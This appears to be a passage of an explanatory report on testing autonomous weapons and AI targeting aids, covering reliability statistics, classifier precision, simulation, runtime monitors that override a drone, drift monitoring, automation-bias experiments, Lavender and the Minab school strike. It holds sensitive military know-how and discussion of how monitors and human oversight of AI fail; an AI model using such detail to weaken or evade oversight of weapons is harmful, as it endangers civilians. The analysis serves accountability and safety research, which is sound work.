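| Fails at most 1 time in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

At ten flights a day, the 2,995 flights would take about ten months. The last row matters because the Pentagon's safety standard generally classes an accident as "improbable" only if its probability is below one in a million. If a program applied that figure to each half-hour mission, a single drone would have to fly nonstop for about 171 years to support that claim by flight tests alone.

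The 95 percent means that a drone with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the chance that a drone that passes is good enough, which also depends on how likely the drone was to be good before the test.

Good drones can also fail the test. One that fails only once in 2,000 flights is twice as reliable as the 1-in-1,000 claim requires, but it has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure. This gives its manufacturer a strong motive to argue that a failure should not count, so testers should define what counts as a failure before the first flight.

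The calculation rests on four assumptions, all of which war undermines: the flights are independent, testers notice every failure, the drone stays the same throughout, and test conditions resemble those of use.

Even on the test range, classifications from the same flight are not independent, because the vehicles share the same light, dust and background. Dust that confuses the classifier about one vehicle will probably confuse it about others too. If the drone encounters 40 vehicles per flight, 75 flights produce 3,000 classifications, but these provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate flights would and may not be enough to support the 1-in-1,000 claim for single vehicles.

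A change in conditions can make test results even more misleading. Suppose the drone never fails in clear air but fails on 1 flight in 20 when there is dust. On a test range where 2 percent of flights meet dust, it fails once in 1,000 flights and has a 74 percent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. If the Army then sends it to a desert where 40 percent of flights meet dust, it fails once in 50 flights. The reliability measured on the range was correct only for the conditions there.

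An enemy is a harder problem for testing than bad weather because the enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose a certain arrangement of branches on a truck makes the classifier mistake it for a tank, and that arrangement occurs by chance on 1 flight in 1,000. Once the enemy discovers this, the arrangement may appear on every flight. A failure rate measured correctly under random conditions would then be too low.

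### Why an accurate classifier can still flag mostly the wrong things

A commander cannot work out from a classifier's error rates alone how many attacks will hit the right targets, as the legal review of the search drone illustrated. Suppose the drone has to classify 1,000 objects in a search area. Ten are enemy tanks, and the rest include sheds, boulders, tractors and cars. The classifier flags 95 percent of the tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other objects.

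On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 tanks and 9.9 of the 990 other objects, so only 49 percent of the objects it flags (9.5 of 19.4) will be tanks.

The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to include separate measures for these results. Recall is the share of real targets that the classifier flags, here 95 percent. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, here 49 percent. Accuracy is the share of all objects that the classifier labels correctly, here about 99 percent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this drone as 99 percent accurate, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be just as accurate, because it would correctly label the 990 of 1,000 objects that are not targets.

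Precision also changes with the area searched. Suppose the 10 tanks are all in one small part of the valley and each square kilometer contains 100 objects. A larger search area then adds objects to misclassify but no tanks.

| Area searched | Objects other than tanks | Tanks flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flagged objects that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 square kilometers | 190 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 83% |
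| 10 square kilometers | 990 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 20 square kilometers | 1,990 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 32% |
| 100 square kilometers | 9,990 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |

The same drone with the same software goes from mostly right to mostly wrong when its assigned area is enlarged. Its accuracy depends on how common tanks are among the objects it encounters. If the tanks were spread evenly over the whole region, a larger area would contain proportionally more of them and the share would stay at 49 percent. A commander who knows where the enemy is can therefore make the weapon much safer by confining it to that place.

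Requiring a higher score would also help. If that reduced the share of tanks flagged to 80 percent and the share of other objects flagged to 0.1 percent, precision would rise to 89 percent in the 10-square-kilometer area but would still be only 44 percent in the 100-square-kilometer area.

Precision counts every false alarm equally, even though an attack on a boulder wastes a munition and an attack on a bus kills people. Testers should therefore report errors separately for each kind of object. If most false alarms are rocks, the Army has a supply problem, but if most are buses, it should not fly the drone anywhere near a road.

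### What simulation can add

A simulator can run far more cases than a test range. The Department of Defense guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and could cover trillions of scenarios. It recommends using them to find the conditions where the weapon begins to fail, then using expensive live flights to test those conditions. If the results of a live flight differ from the simulation, engineers correct the model and run it again.

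This is a sensible way to find faults, but testers cannot use the results of deliberately hard flights directly in the formula above. A drone that fails on 1 in 20 of those flights may fail far less often in ordinary use. To estimate its failure rate in ordinary use, testers need a separate set of flights that represents those conditions.

A simulation also cannot measure the risk from a hazard that its makers left out or got wrong. Three million failure-free runs would support a claim of one failure in a million runs for the simulated drone in its simulated valley and dust. The claim applies to the real drone only as far as the simulation resembles reality. Differences that a person would hardly notice, such as unnaturally sharp edges on simulated vehicles, could make those vehicles easier for the classifier to recognize than real ones.

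The best evidence that a simulation is credible is that it correctly predicted the results of live tests its makers had not used to build it. The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of results as well as the average, because a simulation could get the average right while missing rare poor results. It also recommends running the weapon's actual software and using simulators that the government owns, so that the developer does not control the results. Both may depend on the contract, since a company can refuse to hand over software that the government did not pay to access. Some autonomous software works properly only at normal speed, which removes the main advantage of simulation, running tests faster than in real time.

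A good simulator can contribute a lot to testing. In a report finished in early 2024 on the F-35 fighter's operational tests, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, credited the Joint Simulation Environment, which can create realistic scenarios with dense enemy threats, with making adequate testing possible. The F-35 has a pilot, but the search drone relies on a classifier, so its simulator would also have to reproduce whatever the classifier responds to in a picture, and engineers may not know what that is.

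### Onboard limits and earlier evidence

A weapons program can reduce what it has to prove by adding a runtime monitor, separate software that checks the weapon's behavior in flight and can override the weapon. The search drone's monitor could block any attack outside the boundary or after 30 minutes. The monitor would consist of fixed rules, so engineers could test it much more thoroughly than the classifier and might prove mathematically that the rules always give the right command.

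According to the guidebook, a program with a validated monitor needs less evidence about the rest of the software for certification. That seems reasonable for dangers the monitor can detect. If it reliably stops the drone from firing outside the boundary, nobody needs to test every fault that might send the drone there. But a simple monitor cannot tell a bus from a tank inside the boundary, so the classifier still needs just as much testing. The monitor also needs its own source of information. If it relies on the same satellite signals as the drone, an enemy can deceive both at once.

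Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of new flights needed. The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with what testers already had reason to believe. Suppose the previous version of the drone made 2,000 flights without a failure, and the Army wants to show that the new version fails at most once in 1,000 flights. If testers count each old flight the same as a new one, they need about 995 new flights. If they count each old flight as half a new one, they need about 1,995, and if they count it as a tenth, about 2,795.

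The number of flights therefore depends heavily on a judgment about how similar the two versions are. That is a good reason to have someone other than the manufacturer make the judgment, and to publish it with the result.

### When the software changes

If the software changes after initial operational testing, the directive requires further tests to make sure the change has not weakened critical safety features. How much more testing the weapon needs depends partly on its operating states. An operating state is what the weapon is doing at a given moment, and the state transition matrix shows which states it can move to from there.

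A simplified matrix for a search drone that waits for approval might look like this:

| Present state | Can it begin searching? | Can it wait for approval? | Can it attack? | Can it fly home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Already searching | If the classifier flags a vehicle | Never | If time runs out or the link fails |
| Waiting for approval | If the operator rejects the target | Already waiting | If the operator approves | If time runs out or the link fails |
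| Attacking | After the attack | Never | Already attacking | If time runs out |
| Flying home | Never | Never | Never | Already flying home |

Suppose an update lets the drone attack by itself when it loses its link. The drone still has the same four states, and only the rule for moving from searching to attacking has changed from "never" to "if the link is down and the score is high enough". But the drone may now attack without an operator to catch a mistake, so the classifier, navigation and timer all have to be more dependable than before. The directive recognizes that a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. (This particular change would also make the drone an autonomous weapon and require senior approval.)

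New or revised states also need their own tests. A drone with four states has 12 possible transitions between them, and adding a fifth state raises the number to 20. Even a small new feature can therefore create several new ways for the drone to act at the wrong time.

The matrix is less useful when the classifier has been retrained. The drone has the same states and the same rules for moving between them, but the condition "if the classifier flags a vehicle" now applies to different vehicles. An official who looked only at the matrix would conclude that nothing had changed. The manual warns that repeated training can produce different models even from the same data.

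Testers can run the old and new classifiers on the same large collection of pictures and have people examine every picture on which they disagree. If there are 300 such pictures out of 100,000, people can examine them in a day. This would probably reveal whether the new version has become worse at recognizing ambulances, as long as the collection includes enough of them. It would not reveal a mistake that both versions make.

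Frequent updates also prevent evidence from accumulating. If the Army retrains the classifier every three weeks and flies ten tests a day, it can complete 210 flights before the next version arrives. If there are no failures and flights with earlier versions aren't counted, those tests support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 70 flights. An army that wants both rapid updates and high confidence has to rely on comparisons between versions, because it won't have time to test each one on thousands of flights.

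A drone that learned during its mission would be even harder to test, because it could change between attacks. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly could not go through the testing they would need before armed forces could permissibly field them.

### Watching the weapon in service

Testing has to continue after units receive the weapon. The Department of Defense guidebook's reasons are that complete testing beforehand is often impossible and that many failures with serious consequences are very rare. A fleet of 300 drones that flew ten missions each would make 3,000 flights, about as many as the whole test program needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but a failure in the field might kill someone.

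The directive requires programs to watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more tests. The manual requires programs to decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests, and requires testers to support timely detection of "data drift", which means that the pictures reaching the classifier no longer resemble those it was trained on. It also calls for support for monitoring that may include automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier software version.

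For the search drone, drift might begin with the first snow, or when tank crews weld cages over their turrets to protect against other drones. If the classifier's scores for tanks gradually fell, a monitor could alert the unit. The monitor would be less likely to catch a good decoy, because a decoy works by getting a high score.

Combat records also leave out important information. A drone that the enemy shoots down or jams may never send back its pictures, and these are the flights on which something was most likely to go wrong. After an attack deep in enemy territory, nobody may be able to inspect the wreck to find out whether it was a tank or a tractor. The number of known mistakes could therefore fall just because drones were flying farther into enemy territory. Units should record how many attacks they could not check, so that nobody counts them as successes.

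### Testing AI agents, and the rules for buying them

Software that advises commanders is developing faster than the methods for testing it. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. An AI agent is a program that chooses its own steps toward a goal, uses other software and often remembers earlier work. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026).

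Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. Testers assume they can describe what the system might do, what information it will receive and which other systems it connects to. They assume it behaves repeatably, keeps the same goals, and does not change in ways that make old results obsolete. They also assume that results for separate parts still hold when the parts work together, and that a person can supervise the whole system. Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

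An agent's memory can change its recommendations even when its software stays the same. For example, an agent might recommend sensible targets on Monday, then store a mistaken report about a village and use it in every recommendation by Friday. A rule that requires new tests after a software change would not apply.

Richard and colleagues examined testing practices but did not test any agents, so their review doesn't measure how often agents fail. Their argument concerns using test results to support claims about real use, and it is persuasive for agents that have memory and choose their own sources. It applies much less to the search drone, whose classifier stays fixed during a flight, but it would apply to a program at headquarters that chose targets for the drones.

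They think mature methods may still support narrower claims. Testers could limit the agent to a defined mission, judge its whole sequence of steps instead of its final answer, enforce hard limits while it runs, and measure how much repeated runs differ. Test results would also have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An expiry date would deal with the Friday problem better than any list of software changes. If Agent Network runs on generative AI, however, the Pentagon would be improvising, because its manual on testing AI does not yet cover generative AI.

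In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Pentagon's purchasing rules direct program offices to do these tests. They invented two programs and followed both through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. One program used AI to recommend targets to a human operator, and the other used conventional software to plan aircraft routes. For each stage, they rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

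| Subject | Guidance for the AI targeting program |
|---|---|
| AI testing | Explicit, but only with supplementary guidance |
| Data and the rights to use it | Partial |
| Cybersecurity and tracing each release to its data and model | Partial |
| Monitoring, retraining and updates | Partial |
| Human oversight | Partial |

The core rules were generally adequate for the route planner, but for the targeting program, the specific advice on AI testing came from separate documents by the department's chief digital and AI office. A program office unaware of those documents could follow the core rules and still test the classifier like ordinary software. Lugo and Davis also found no standard criteria for detecting drift or deciding when to retrain, so an office might treat a significantly different model as a routine update. They recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway.

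One analyst made all the ratings, and the programs were fictional, so the results are informed judgments about written rules and do not show how real offices behave. The list of governing documents also omits the 2024 manual, which does require programs to set triggers for new tests and calls for timely detection of drift. Including it might have improved the rating for monitoring, though the manual gives no numerical limit for drift. The main finding, that important instructions are scattered, probably still holds, since even this careful study omitted one of the most relevant documents.

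### A smaller test office

Many of these safeguards depend on DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983 to assess weapons tests independently of the people buying the weapons. It approves operational test plans for the largest programs and others under its oversight. It also directs further tests of new operating states and the collection of data after initial operational testing.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and nonessential work. He also said the change would save more than $300 million a year and help get weapons to troops faster. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that such a small staff might not be able to oversee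 critical programs properly. The two-thirds funding cut proposed for fiscal 2027 would be in addition to these reductions.

Hegseth's position has some merit. The armed services have their own test agencies, which conduct most of the tests, and a central office that duplicates their paperwork delays weapons without making them safer. But the services also want the weapons, which is why an independent office exists. Autonomous weapons need more of that office's attention than older weapons did because their software keeps changing.

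The staff cut leaves every test requirement in place, but it makes DOT&E more likely to fail to order tests that the rules leave to its discretion. When an update gives the search drone a new way to start an attack, someone in the office has to notice the change, understand it and order the test. With half as many people and more updates, the office will probably miss more of these changes.

### How reliable is reliable enough

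The Pentagon has published no minimum reliability for autonomous weapons. The directive requires tests to a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a drone that might hit a bus should face a stricter standard than one that can only hit a radar on a mountaintop. Officials still need a benchmark for the results, and the main candidates are a human's performance, the performance of the weapon the drone would replace, and a fixed ceiling on errors.

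Human performance is an appealing standard because if the search drone attacks fewer wrong vehicles than soldiers do, replacing the soldiers should save lives. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends using human performance as a baseline, but it says that suitable standards may not exist and that the tools for this are still in development. The comparison also depends on which humans are chosen, since a rested expert with a clear picture makes fewer mistakes than a frightened 20-year-old at night. For some tasks, such as stopping a missile seconds from a ship, no person could do the job.

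Comparing the drone with the weapon it replaces is closer to the decision a commander faces. If the alternative is an artillery barrage, a drone that sometimes misidentifies a vehicle may still be the safer choice. But armies tend to use cheap weapons more often. Suppose artillery harms civilians on 1 mission in 50 and the drone on 1 in 200. If the Army replaces 100 artillery missions with 1,000 drone missions, the expected number of missions that harm civilians rises from 2 to 5, even though each drone mission is only a quarter as likely to harm them. The comparison should therefore account for how many missions the Army expects to carry out with each weapon.

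A fixed limit on the error rate, such as one wrong attack in 1,000, is the easiest standard to test and the hardest to argue away after a disappointing result. But any particular number is somewhat arbitrary. It could rule out a drone that would have been safer than the artillery used in its place, or allow one that is worse than the soldiers it replaces. Using the same limit everywhere would also be a mistake, because a classifier that is mostly right in a small, well-chosen area can be mostly wrong in a large one.

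The best rule might be a separate error ceiling for each kind of surroundings, no looser than the estimated record of the weapon the drone would replace there. Officials would also have to consider how many missions they expect in total. This would take more work than declaring a weapon "reliable", but commanders would know where it is reliable, and outsiders could check the claim if the department released the figures. A human standard could supplement the ceilings wherever testers can give people and the drone the same pictures, time and targets, and count the mistakes of both.

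## Whether a human supervisor catches the machine's errors

A person who checks a weapon's targets is a safeguard that sometimes fails, and testers can measure how often, much as they measure a classifier's error rate. The few relevant experiments suggest that trained people catch many wrong recommendations but far from all. There are also good reasons to expect them to catch fewer when they have little time, when the machine is usually right, and when they see only the data the machine used.

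### Two error rates multiplied

Suppose 5 percent of the targets that the search drone proposes are wrong, and an operator has to approve each one. A wrong attack then requires two mistakes:

chance of a wrong attack = chance that the proposal is wrong × chance that the operator approves a wrong proposal

If 5 percent of the machine's proposals are wrong and the operator catches 90 percent of those, 0.5 percent of all proposals lead to a wrong attack. If the operator catches only half, 2.5 percent do, which is five times as many.

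An operator who checks carefully at the start of a shift may be less careful by the end. A tired operator overlooks details, and a rushed one reads the label on the screen without studying the vehicle. An operator who has seen the drone identify a hundred vehicles correctly may stop looking for mistakes. This last tendency, to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is called automation bias.

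Improving the machine can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If engineers cut the drone's wrong proposals from 5 percent to 1 percent, but the operator, now more trusting, catches half of them instead of 90 percent, wrong attacks stay at 0.5 percent of proposals. It is also hard to stay alert for rare errors. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is wrong and an operator checks 50 a day, a wrong one comes up about every 20 days.

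The operator's chance of catching a mistake also depends on what they can see besides the drone's own data. If the screen shows only the drone's picture with a box around a "tank", dust that misled the classifier may mislead the operator too. If the drone's position is wrong, the map the operator sees will also be wrong. A second drone viewing the vehicle from another side, or a soldier who can see the road, gives the operator a way to check the first picture.

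### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. In it, 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They learned to tell the aircraft apart by their wings and tails, and practiced on five without time pressure. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they saw a recommendation that the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly made the recommendation right or wrong.

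People who knew least about AI changed their answers in response to its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge gives people too much confidence. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice.

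These figures count every change of mind, including those that followed good advice, so they don't measure how often people made mistakes. The participants were also poor at the task, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer, so the study is better evidence on who defers to AI than on how well a competent operator would supervise it.

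Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians.

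The cadets did not necessarily catch the other 91.7 percent of the AI's errors. There were only two possible answers, so a cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft would see the wrong advice as confirmation and have no reason to switch. The numbers of trials suggest that the 8.3 percent is a share of all the wrong advice, including these cases. The cadets had misidentified 23 percent of the practice aircraft. If their own first answers were wrong equally often in the timed rounds, they would have agreed with about 31 percent of the AI's errors (23 percent plus 8.3 percent). On the same assumption, the civilians, who misidentified 48 percent of the practice aircraft, would have agreed with about 66 percent.

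These rough estimates suggest that a supervisor's own skill at identifying targets may matter more than resistance to automation bias. If a machine is wrong 5 percent of the time and its supervisors catch errors at the rate estimated for the cadets, about 1.6 percent of its proposals would lead to wrong attacks, roughly midway between the rates for the careful and careless operators above.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust of AI because, judging from the trial counts, it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

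The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment could not show this. The cadets differed from the civilians in other ways, and took the test three years later, after AI had become much more familiar. None of them was tired or under fire, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice a danger that the machine fails to report.

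A newer civilian study, an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), helps explain how supervision fails. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. So an operator can fail to check the machine's confident mistakes and also dismiss its correct advice. Telling operators to trust the machine less would address only the first problem, and might make the second worse.

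### How the Army and Navy prepare their crews

An organization can strongly affect how its crews supervise a weapon. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defense system with Aegis, the combat system on many Navy warships. The two systems have similar automatic modes, but the Army and Navy prepared their crews very differently.

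| | Patriot crews | Aegis crews |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred approach | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Navy training and doctrine favored human decisions |
| Identifying aircraft | Crews tended to trust the computer's identification | Several qualified sailors took part, and could identify aircraft manually even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it emphasized rote drills over judgment | A 1991 manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction |

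According to CSET, the Army's guidance, its training and the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot needed a person's approval to fire, and a person approved the wrong target. The crews had the authority to say no, but their training had given them little practice in deciding when to refuse.

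The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes crew from shooting down an airliner that their computer had tracked correctly. The 1991 manual also shows how skepticism can lead to the wrong decision. It told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and could not get the right identification signal. That assumption might save a ship from a missile, but it could also lead sailors to kill the crew of a friendly jet with a broken transmitter.

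The comparison shows that the same formal power to stop an attack can be much more useful in one unit than in another, though it does not show which service makes fewer mistakes. Supervising the search drone may also be harder than these crews' experience suggests, because Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules that a crew can learn, while nobody can give an operator a complete list of what will confuse the drone's classifier.

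Lauren Kahn co-wrote the CSET paper and the reports on both aircraft experiments. Studies of experienced operators by unrelated teams would make the evidence much stronger, though her role in all three is no reason to doubt them.

### The supervisor who can only say stop

A supervisor who can only stop a weapon has to notice that an attack is starting, understand what the weapon is attacking, decide whether that is wrong and send a command, which the weapon then has to receive. If these steps take longer than the attack, the supervisor cannot prevent it.

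Suppose the search drone signals that it has chosen a target and then dives at it from 500 meters away at 100 kilometers an hour. It arrives in 18 seconds. An attentive operator might need 3 seconds to notice the alert, 8 to study the picture, 2 to decide and press the button, and 1 for the signal to reach the drone. That leaves 4 seconds. If the operator is watching another drone and takes 10 seconds to notice the alert, the command arrives 3 seconds late.

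A drone that reliably strikes before anyone can react is not operator-supervised under the directive's definition, even if an operator is watching the screen and the stop button works. Testers should therefore measure how quickly typical operators respond when supervising as many drones as they will in war, and count how often the stop command comes too late.

The effect of a distracted supervisor also depends on the drone's mode. Suppose 5 percent of the drone's proposed attacks are wrong, and the operator responds in time to only 80 percent of proposals but catches 90 percent of the errors among those. If the drone waits for approval, it does nothing when the operator fails to answer, so only 0.4 percent of proposals lead to wrong attacks. If it attacks unless someone stops it, the figure is 1.4 percent. However, the drone that waits for approval also forgoes a fifth of its correct attacks.

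Car makers have had trouble keeping people ready to intervene. US regulators investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers while the driver supervises, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. They concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update with more prominent alerts. Regulators opened a new investigation the following April, and CSET wrote that the effect of the changes was not yet clear. Military operators are better trained and more disciplined than most drivers, but they can also lose attention.

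More alerts can also make a problem harder to recognize. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 shut off over the Atlantic in 2009, the pilots faced so many warnings that they had trouble recognizing that the plane had stalled. CSET also reports a concern that reliance on automation had eroded pilots' skills. A drone operator who watches correct attacks for weeks and must suddenly prevent a wrong one could face a similar problem.

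### When the operator loses the link

When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, as happens in Ukraine, it matters a great deal whether the drone is homing on a target the operator already chose or selecting one itself.

Many small attack drones in Ukraine lose their signal in the last few hundred meters before the target, because they fly low and the defenders' jammers are close. One solution is for the pilot to mark a vehicle on the video and let software steer the drone into it. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 also attacked targets that operators had chosen, but Russia's V2U drone reportedly selects targets itself.

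With homing, the operator checks the target before the link fails, and that check is still recent when the drone hits. If the search drone loses its link as it begins its 18-second dive, the operator's picture of the target is 18 seconds old at impact. A car at 40 kilometers an hour could cover 200 meters in that time, so someone could still drive into danger. The tracking software might also switch from the tank to a truck passing in front of it. Testers can measure how often that happens, and the drone can break off its attack if it loses track of the marked vehicle.

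If the drone instead looks for a new target after losing its link, no human checks that target, and the drone attacks anything the classifier wrongly selects.

An army that wants its drones to survive jamming therefore doesn't have to let them choose their own targets. Homing solves much of the problem when a pilot can see the target before the jamming takes effect, but it doesn't help if jamming covers the whole route and nobody has found the target yet. That situation is the strongest military case for letting a drone search alone, but the jamming also prevents anyone from correcting the drone's mistakes.

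### The dispute over Lavender

Speed can also weaken human checks when software recommends targets and people carry out the strikes. The best-known case is Lavender, Israeli software described by journalist Yuval Abraham. His sources said that the military knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that the 20-second human check often served mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If this is accurate, the check could reveal an error when the target was a woman, but not when the program had wrongly marked a male civilian as a fighter, so even alert operators would have caught very few errors.

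Israel says its analysts must examine each target independently, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to review each target was probably incorrect. They also think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated the software's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

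Both sides agree that the military used software to help identify suspected militants and that people remained part of the process. They disagree about how long those people took and what they checked, and Israel has published no records that would settle the dispute. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the case for human approval still does not seem much stronger, because an operator who correctly follows a rule that tolerates many errors will approve many wrong targets even without any automation bias.

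### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab, according to the Associated Press (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, and a UN mission counted 157 deaths.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. By 2026 the school had its own website. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a preliminary US finding that the American military was responsible and had used outdated targeting data.

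Two later reports describe chances to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources also told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were part of the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

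AI's role is less clear. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that during the campaign, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and other data, proposed which unit should strike a target, and generated attack plans. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI or other technical tools were to blame. It also reported that Claude, which worked with Maven to identify points of interest, did not directly create targets. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

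Even if Bloomberg is right, AI may not have caused the mistake. Either a program or a person could recommend the site as a target when using a database that lists it as a naval base. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not reporting the result of an investigation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, had already said that humans make the final decisions on strikes.

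If people did approve this strike, they could have caught the error without a better algorithm. They could have checked a recent satellite image or the school's website, either of which could have shown that the old entry was wrong. A reviewer who sees the target, the intelligence and the attack plan in one system may think that several sources agree when they all rest on the same old record.

The time staff had to check each target is also unclear. The Decoder cites reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but staff could have reviewed many at once or prepared them before the war. The time per target also depends on how many people checked them, which is not given in the reports.

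More than 120 House Democrats and 46 Democratic senators asked the Pentagon in March for answers about the strike. Cooper's command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to CNN's reporting in Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

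On September 16 the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and nobody representing the Pentagon. The witnesses' warning fits what is known about Minab, but the hearing did not establish what AI contributed to that strike.

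To calculate how many errors its reviewers catch, an army needs better records of what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been involved, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

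### When a human makes the defense worse

In defense against missiles, a supervisor can do more harm than good. The calculation with two error rates includes only wrong attacks that go ahead, but a person can also block or delay a correct one. Suppose a ship's gun detects 100 objects approaching the ship at high speed during a war. Ninety-nine are missiles and one is a friendly aircraft, and the gun would fire at all of them. A supervisor has a 50 percent chance of saving the aircraft, but also holds fire too long on 3 percent of the missiles. On average, that lets about three missiles through.

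This is a good argument for the Phalanx's automatic mode on the open sea. It is much weaker for the search drone, which can usually wait a minute and has no crew to protect. The delay benefits people the drone might have attacked by mistake.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is to give the supervisor information that the machine did not use. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), for the finding that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. The Minab case also supports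 this remedy, because separate evidence about the school existed.

The second source has to actually be independent. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI program could catch the next outdated entry by comparing old target files with new satellite images, but it will probably repeat the mistake if it only searches the same files again.

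Forced delays have less evidence behind them. People in the aircraft experiments had 7 or 10 seconds, but the experiments didn't test whether a compulsory pause would have helped. Extra time is useful only if the operator has something to check, such as a second camera angle. The Minab case suggests that a warning is not enough, if officials really ignored the ones in their software. A lock that blocks approval until someone rechecks an old record would be harder to ignore, though people in a hurry might learn to confirm the check without doing it.

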